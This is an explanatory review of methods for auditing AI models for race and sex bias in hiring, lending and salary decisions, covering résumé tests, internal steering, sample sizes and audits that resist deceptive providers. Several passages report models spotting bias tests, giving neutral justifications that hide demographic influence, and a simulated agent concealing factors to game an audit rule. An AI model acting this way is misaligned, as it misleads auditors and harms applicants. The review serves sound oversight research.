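Keita and colleagues turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same, but changed the name, the title, the pronouns, a line about memberships and languages, and a few descriptive words. In one pair, Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

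Each model estimated salaries while playing two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The average estimates for the male versions were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher in all ten combinations of model and role.

A further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models tested the effects of the name line and the descriptions separately. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three models and had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the expert role, these details had a clear effect only in Llama. Descriptions typical of men raised the estimate by 1.0 to 2.9 percent across all four models and both roles.

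Whether the test should change the descriptions as well as the name is the same dispute as whether the example lender's twin should live in the same street. An employer could regard "technical lead" as real information about a candidate. But if people tend to describe men and women differently, a test that changes only the name will miss gaps that arise through those descriptions.

The signal may also be weaker for one group than for another. In a separate check, four models identified the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8 percent of the time. For most of the other white versions, the models answered that they could not tell. When an audit measures a gap between Black and white versions, the model may therefore be identifying the applicants' race only in the Black versions.

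### Which groups the models favour

The largest recent studies disagree about the direction of bias.

| Study | What the auditors changed | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Phone interview | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 |
| Karvonen and Marks | Signals of race or sex, or the college | Interview | Black applicants and women favoured by up to 12 points in realistic prompts |
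| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, memberships, descriptions | Salary | Men's estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, approval, ranking | No difference remained significant after correction for 36 tests |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. They suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias went too far and that the newest models are moving towards neutrality. The pattern among later models is well supported, but the evidence for the earlier generation comes from GPT-3.5 alone, the only model from 2023 in the study. The study also cannot separate the effect of training against bias from other changes between models.

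Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is informative about simple requests. In hiring, the approval rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white applicants, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant after the correction. However, the researchers used only 12 invented profiles for each field and a few lines of instructions, with no description of the employer. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias when the prompts had so little detail.

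The model Qwen3.5-397B appears in two of the studies. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points when Gao and colleagues showed it real postings with the employer's name, but its ratings showed no clear difference in the simpler test.

Showing a model identical applications side by side is even less useful. The five models ranked them equal every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked the purpose of these requests, the models described 89 percent of them as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by having the models rank four applications of different quality and rotating the names among them. Only 2 percent of the answers then mentioned such a test. In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places. The researchers conclude that the audit's design matters as much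 as demographic bias, but the demographic differences were close to zero, so even a small design effect would match them.

A model may also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In the test by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 invited women to interview 2.12 points more often than men, while the DeepSeek model in the salary study gave men higher estimates from the name line alone. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but Vohra and Ravikiran cite an earlier study that found bias in both directions within one set of models. An employer that audits interview decisions should not assume the result also applies to pay.

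### Changing the model from inside

An auditor with the model file can also alter the model's internal representation of sex or race. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction among those numbers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, located the direction for sex with sentences containing gender stereotypes. For race they used sentences in African American and mainstream white English. They then tested each case as follows:

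1. Remove any explicit mention of sex or race from the text.
2. Subtract whatever the internal numbers already contain along the direction. This is the same kind of projection that FairML applies to a table.
3. Add the direction back at a strength λ, from −1 (male or white) to +1 (female or Black).
4. Fit a straight line to the model's answers at each strength. Its slope is the model's sensitivity.

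New internal numbers = original numbers − existing component + λ × direction

The researchers compared this method with changes to the text on four tasks: judging defendants from one written utterance, rating 1,000 German loan applicants, deciding college applications and answering medical exam questions. All the models were small and publicly downloadable, including versions specialised in law, finance and medicine.

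Both methods mostly found little difference in the college and medical tasks. The table shows selected results from the other two tasks in percentage points. A positive figure means the model rated women as bad credit risks more often than men, or convicted Black defendants more often than white ones.

| Task and model | Name or dialect changed | Sex or race stated | Internal change | Internal change, direction from other texts |
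|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, Llama-3.1-8B | −4.26 | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Credit, Fin-Llama3 | −1.84 | +1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 |
| Conviction, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Conviction, Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Conviction, Saul-7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Stating the applicant's sex changed Llama's credit ratings by less than 1 point, while the internal change shifted them by 5.11 points, to the disadvantage of men. The contrast was larger for Saul-7B, a model for legal text. Changing the defendant's dialect raised its conviction rate by 2.91 points, while the internal change raised it by 19.66.

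### Whether an internal response shows discrimination

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that their method detects real risks that ordinary tests miss. However, the method and the tests report their results on different scales. A test on the text measures the difference between two groups, whereas the method's internal figure is a slope per unit of λ. The sentences used to find the direction set the size of that unit, and a loan application may never move the model by a full unit.

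The example lender's weight of 2 on N is also a slope. It produces a gap of 3.2 points between groups whose average neighbourhood scores differ by 1.6, but only 0.2 points if the averages differ by 0.1. An auditor who knows the slope still has to find out how much the groups' averages differ among real applicants.

The result can also change greatly with the sentences used to derive the direction for race. When the researchers used other texts, the figure for Saul-7B fell from 19.66 to 4.62. They attribute the drop to the two directions coming from different layers of the model and having different scales.

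Names provide a more realistic check. With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, Llama's credit gap was 4.26 points, close to the internal result. When the researchers also included names that are at least 90 percent male or female, the gap fell to 1.26. Many ordinary names are sometimes used by the other sex, so the gap for typical applicants may be nearer 1 point than 5. The fall is so sharp that the most exclusive names may also differ in other ways, such as how rare they are.

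In the conviction task, the realistic tests mostly contradict the internal one. Llama and Ministral convicted speakers of African American English slightly less often than speakers of mainstream white English, and people explicitly described as Black much less often than those described as white. Only the internal change had the opposite effect. Models may have learned to respond cautiously when a text mentions race, but that would not explain the dialect results.

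The method left other information largely intact. In the credit task, the internal change altered the measured influence of the main financial inputs, such as credit history, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names altered it by up to 0.07. An auditor can therefore use internal tests to look for possible discrimination, but needs realistic text to establish whether applicants would experience it.

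Removing a representation can give stronger evidence than adding one. Karvonen and Marks started with résumés on which models already treated applicants differently by race or sex. They moved the models' internal component for race or sex to the midpoint between the groups, and the gaps fell below 2.5 points, usually below 1. Because the gaps had appeared on realistic inputs, this drop is good evidence that the models had relied on race or sex.

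The same change reduced gaps between anonymous résumés that mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, and those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. This suggests that the models were using the college partly as a signal of race, not only of academic prestige. The change did little harm to some models, but it lowered the Gemma-3 models' scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7 percent.

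### Checking a model's own account

Auditors can't rely on simply asking the model what influenced its decision. Karvonen and Marks found that the models' written reasoning contained neutral justifications even when their decisions differed by race or sex.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' explanations of their answers with their behaviour. Five models answered questions and rated the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed one factor at a time, usually in three ways, and recorded how often the answer changed.

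In one question, Helen and John interview for an engineering job. Helen does badly on the difficult maths questions and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named John when asked who is good at maths.

| Factor | Importance reported by the model | Measured effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, including gender | 0.0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 |
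| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The researchers say the model suppressed the role of gender. But their procedure for such questions swaps the identities of the two people, so Helen becomes the one who did well and "Helen" becomes the correct answer. Even a model that did not use gender would therefore change its answer.

Swapping the behaviours should produce the same story as swapping the names, but the table shows no effect from swapping behaviours, so at least one of the edits probably did not work as intended. A better test would keep each candidate's performance the same and change only the candidate's gender. The researchers also report that models often understated the effect of identity in other questions about social bias, but the same flaw could affect some of those results.

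The researchers' advice on choosing what to check does not depend on this case. If an auditor with few queries tested mainly the factors that the model rates as important, a factor rated zero would go untested. A simulated agent that maximised its score under this rule hid 37 percent of factors. Reserving 10 percent of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the agent's ratings made about 98 percent of those ratings truthful. Real models followed these incentives reliably only when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each choice.

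### Auditing one hiring decision

Rejected applicants want an explanation of their own case, which a group average cannot provide. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the hiring-software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposed scoring every applicant twice, once as they are and once with race, sex and age set to the values of the privileged groups:

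Shift = actual score − score with the protected attributes replaced

The audit flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. This paired test for one person needs only two queries.

An earlier version of the method used raw attributions, which divide a score among the inputs as SHAP does, and ranked decisions by the protected attributes' share of the total attribution. On the Adult census data, this share had an AUC of 0.265 for identifying decisions that replacement would change, which is worse than guessing. The size of the shift had an AUC of 0.963.

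The share fails because it ignores how close the applicant is to the cut-off. Take two applicants from group +1 and the second lender's formula, 2N + I − 1.9A:

| Applicant | Score | Score if A were −1 | Share of attribution from A | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1, I = 0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 49% | No, approved both times |
| N = 1.5, I = −2 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 28% | Yes, from rejected to approved |

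A ranking by share would put the first applicant ahead of the second, although only the second lost a loan because of A.

The AUC of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because the same replacement produces the shift and defines the decisions to be found. An auditor who can calculate the shift already knows which decisions change. The useful comparison is with reviewing applicants by group. Checking the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts found 55 percent of the applicants who would have advanced after replacement, compared with 6 percent when group membership set the order, though an auditor could find all of them by reading the flags.

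Barach tested the method on logistic regressions trained for the study, not on real hiring software, and some of the results do not fit the method's description. If replacement gives everyone the most favourable values, no score should fall. Yet replacement turned more than half of all acceptances into rejections (about 7 percent of all decisions) and lowered men's scores by 7.49 points on average. This may be because the study treats people over 40 as disadvantaged and replaces their ages with younger ones. Older people tend to earn more in the Adult data, so making them younger would lower their scores.

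The explanations given to applicants can also be incomplete. In the paper's worked example, replacing the protected attributes raised a woman's score by 38 points, which changed the decision from rejection to acceptance. The effects listed for her sex, age and race add up to only 21.5 points, because they come from a simpler surrogate model.

Applying the method to a language model would be even harder, because the auditor would have to rewrite the résumé. If a model as unstable as Llama-3.1-8B gave a different answer after one change of name, the reason could easily have nothing to do with race. The auditor would need to try several names from each group before telling an applicant that they were denied an interview because of their race.

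## Sample size and trust: what a black-box audit can certify

An auditor needs many queries to measure a gap between groups, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because the people tested are only a sample of those the model will judge. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it cannot show whether the auditor received the same answers ordinary users would get.

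### The cost of measuring a gap

Suppose an auditor draws n people at random from each of two groups and subtracts one approval rate from the other. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the sample size for a single average in Quantitative Input Influence, also covers this difference:

Chance of an error of ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε² / sum of squared ranges)

A range is the most that one person's decision can change the estimate, which here is 1/n. There are 2n decisions, so the squared ranges add up to 2n × 1/n² = 2/n, and the bound becomes 2 × exp(−nε²). Setting it to 5 percent gives the sample needed for 95 percent confidence:

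n = ln(40) / ε² ≈ 3.689 / ε²

| Largest error | People needed per group | Random people needed if one group is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 369 | about 18,600 |
| 0.05 | 1,476 | about 74,500 |
| 0.01 | 36,889 | about 1.86 million |

The last column assumes that the auditor cannot select people by group. Of 74,500 random people, about 745 belong to the small group. That is enough because the rest give an almost exact estimate of the larger group's approval rate.

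An auditor who knows everyone's group can draw 1,476 people from each, if the smaller group has that many. A group that makes up 1 percent of a lender's 20,000 applicants has only 200. Even if the auditor tested every applicant, the estimated gap among future applicants could be off by nearly 10 percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any approval rates, so it often overstates the sample needed. For the example lender's approval rates of 89 and 11 percent, the usual normal approximation requires only about 300 people per group for an error of 0.05. Because the true gap is 78 percentage points, twenty people per group would almost always be enough to show that it exceeds 5 points, even using Hoeffding's inequality.

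An auditor rarely knows in advance whether a gap will be that large. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, therefore tested people one at a time and stopped once the evidence was strong enough. They audited income models for a gap of more than 5 points between men and women, with a limit of 4,000 queries. The audits took roughly 200 queries on average when the true gap was about 17 points, and about 2,400 when it was about 9 points. At the smaller gap, 25 to 30 percent of the audits ended without a verdict. Using all 4,000 queries gave the right verdict at least 95 percent of the time.

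The stopping rule does not guarantee a particular error rate. In one test, 2 of 20 audits failed a model that was within the limit.

Query limits matter less when the auditor has the model file, as the journalists in Rotterdam did. Calculating SHAP values makes the limits more important because it requires running the model many times for each person.

### Choosing queries to learn more

In active auditing, the auditor uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next query. *Audit Me If You Can* introduced an active method for estimating the difference in a language classifier's AUC between two groups. AUC here measures how well the classifier ranks abusive comments above harmless ones.

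1. Query a small sample from both groups.
2. Train two surrogates that match the answers so far. Push one towards the largest possible gap and the other towards the smallest.
3. Query the texts on which the two surrogates disagree most.
4. Repeat until the two gaps are close, then report their midpoint.

The surrogates don't have to be accurate imitations for this to work. They only have to identify which texts would narrow the range.

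The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target. This is a weaker standard than the 95 percent confidence used above.

| Classifier | Target error | Random sampling within groups | Active auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| Abusive comments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Occupations, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |
| Occupations, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |

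The largest saving, a factor of 41, came under favourable conditions. The researchers had built a large bias into the abuse classifier, and both it and the surrogates were versions of BERT, a language model. With GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model unlike the surrogates, the saving was a factor of five. For the first 100 to 120 queries, active auditing was less accurate than random sampling. *Audit Me If You Can* also warns that the range between the surrogates is only a rough guide to uncertainty when they differ in design from the audited model. Repeatedly training the surrogates takes considerable computing power, which may cancel part of the saving for a small organisation.

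Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, query the model about people from different groups together. For two groups, the provider reports only whether the first person's decision was better than, the same as or worse than the second's. The average of these comparisons over random pairs gives the gap in approval rates. The auditor keeps a list of the comparison rules that fit every answer so far, and queries a pair only if those rules predict different answers for it. The provider reveals less about its model this way than by disclosing each decision.

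After 1,000 queries on three datasets, this method generally had much smaller errors than direct sampling. For a linear model trained on the COMPAS data, the error was about 0.00002. Changing the decision for one defendant would move the gap by more than that, so the method must have identified the decisions almost perfectly.

Ajarra and Basu also proved that their method can save more queries as the required precision increases. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of queries random sampling needs, but adds a roughly fixed number to what their method needs, as long as the model's "star number" is finite. The star number is the size of the largest collection of pairs in which any one answer could change without changing the others.

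### The limit for flexible models

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that active auditing has no advantage over random sampling if the model could be any function at all. They considered every model consistent with the answers an auditor has received, and calculated how far apart the gaps of two such models could be:

Range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

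The largest possible range is 2, because a gap can lie anywhere between −1 and +1. The formula depends on how many people the auditor queries from each group, not on which ones, so choosing them cleverly cannot help.

If the auditor queries 1,476 people from each of two groups of 100,000, the range of possible gaps is still 1.97 wide. Yet by Hoeffding's inequality, if the model is fixed and the people are chosen at random, the same sample measures the gap to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. This is because a random sample is unlikely to be very unrepresentative. The range is wider because it allows for every model that would have given the same answers, including one the company might switch to after the audit.

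Active auditing can do better only if the model's outputs for some people restrict its possible outputs for others. The example lender is an extreme case, because the four queries that reveal its weights also let an auditor calculate everyone's score, but only if the auditor knows that the score is a weighted sum.

Ajarra and Basu make this assumption explicit by requiring a finite star number. For a fully flexible model, the star number grows without limit as the population grows, because the model's decision about any one person could change independently of the others. *Audit Me If You Can* makes the looser assumption that the audited classifier behaves like something its surrogates could learn.

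Godinot and colleagues audited 10 percent of each of three datasets to test how restrictive real types of model are. On the Adult census data, linear models left a very small range of possible gaps, while some tree-based models left almost the full range of 2. Commercial models are often flexible too. An auditor who uses active queries should therefore keep some random queries as a check, because the guarantee from random queries does not depend on the type of model.

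### Checking answers against known cases

All these calculations assume that the provider answers honestly, but it may give an auditor fairer answers than it gives its users. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose that auditors collect cases whose correct answers they already know. If the provider gets too many of these cases wrong, the auditor concludes that its answers probably do not come from the model that users get.

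The method's two main assumptions are that the auditor keeps the cases private and that an honest model stays below the permitted number of contradictions. Privacy is necessary because the check provably offers no protection if the provider knows what the auditor expects. The second assumption may fail for a company that really has equalised its results, as the second lender did, if the groups repay at different rates.

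The chance of detection depends on how much the known outcomes differ between groups. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other repay, a model that approves both groups at the same rate must get some of the known outcomes wrong. If both groups repay equally often, a model can approve them at the same rate without getting any wrong, so the check has no power.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give a formula for this chance, but it contains a sign error. The formula divides the distance from the correct answers to the nearest answers with equal rates by the distance the auditor permits. For two queries and a ratio of 0.5, the published formula gives a probability of 116 percent, and correcting the sign gives 6 percent. With a ratio of 0.2, the corrected chance is about 75 percent for 100 queries and over 99 percent for 400.

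Even the corrected figures are probably too optimistic. The formula treats every model within the permitted distance as equally likely. With many queries, nearly all such models lie close to the limit, where a few more contradictions would expose them, but real models may not be that close.

The experiments were less encouraging. They used employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, with 100 to 5,000 queries. Recognising smiles is an easy task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on contradictions, and the largest gap that could escape detection fell to zero as queries increased. In the other three tests, some unfairness could escape detection even with 5,000 queries.

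The main difficulty is collecting private, correctly labelled cases for every task. This is especially hard in lending because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Hiding which queries belong to the audit

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use cryptography to hide the auditor's choice of people:

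1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidates.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random sample. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares some answers with check cases whose true answers it already has.

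The provider therefore cannot tailor its answers to the sample. If a share f of the answers is false, the chance that at least one of k check cases reveals this is

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × f)^k

The table gives the researchers' calculations for 50 check cases and a provider that wants to conceal half its gap. The figures are for q = 0.8, where q is the chance that the provider cannot recognise a check case.

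| Data and groups | True gap | Smaller group's share | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, sex | 2.8 points | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 8% | 2% | 3% |

Detection was rare in the hate speech data partly because one group was small, but also because there was so little unfairness to conceal.

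The improvement shown in the table is uncertain because the calculation assumes that a provider facing hidden queries would leave a wide safety margin in case the sample was unlucky. Godinot and colleagues proved that such a margin is enough to pass reliably, but not that a provider needs one. If a provider is willing to risk failing, the chance of detection might be no higher than in an ordinary audit.

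The cryptography itself is fast. A database of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and retrieving one took about a millisecond, excluding preparation, so an auditor could retrieve answers for 1,476 people from each of two groups in about three seconds. The greater burden falls on the provider, which has to run its model on every candidate, so a regulator would probably need legal power to require this. The candidates must also resemble the people the model is normally used to assess, or the result will be weak evidence of how the model behaves in practice.

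### Repeating the audit after deployment

An audit covers only the version of the model that the auditor tested. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) describes mathematically which updates do not change a fairness measure, but leaves continuous monitoring to future work. For now, the safest approach is to draw a new random sample after each update.

Repeated audits need larger samples because each one is another chance to be wrong. If 12 independent monthly audits each have a 5 percent chance of missing the true gap by more than 0.05, the chance that at least one does so is 46 percent. Under Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the chance for the whole year below 5 percent requires 2,470 people per group each month, instead of the 1,476 required for a single audit.

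Showing that an update made a model fairer is harder still. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, ran the original and updated models on the same new cases in each period and calculated

Change in disparity = average over periods of (size of the updated model's gap − size of the original model's gap)

The cases must be independent and correctly labelled, and the developers must not have used them to train or choose an update. The auditor also needs continued access to the original model.

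In one simulation, Ceross and Zhu audited the models' true-positive rates 2,000 times, with ten periods per audit and 1,250 cases per period. They compared two standard ways of calculating a 95 percent interval from the same data. An audit reached a conclusion only if its interval showed a change of more than half a percentage point or ruled out a change that large.

| Type of interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
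|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 85% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval produced more correct conclusions, but about one in ten of its conclusions was wrong, compared with one in 27 for the percentile interval. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that the disparity had fallen, when it had not fallen by the required amount. An organisation that chose the interval that more often gave a clear result would choose the less reliable one.

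Measuring the size of a gap without its direction also introduces a bias. Suppose the original model approves 50 percent of both groups, while the updated one approves 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other, so the true gap has grown by 5 points. In samples of 2,000 and 500 people, the original model will usually show a small gap by chance. Ignoring direction prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling out, so the original model's measured gap averages 2 points instead of zero, and the measured increase averages only 3 points. Testing more people in each period reduces this bias, but adding more periods doesn't.

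A smaller gap in error rates between groups may not mean that anyone is better off. Ceross and Zhu used US census employment data to compare the false-positive rates of updated and original models for Black and white people. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap by 0.7 points. When they weighted records by the number of people each represented, the gap widened by 0.5 points. Under both methods, the updated models produced more false positives for Black people than the originals did.
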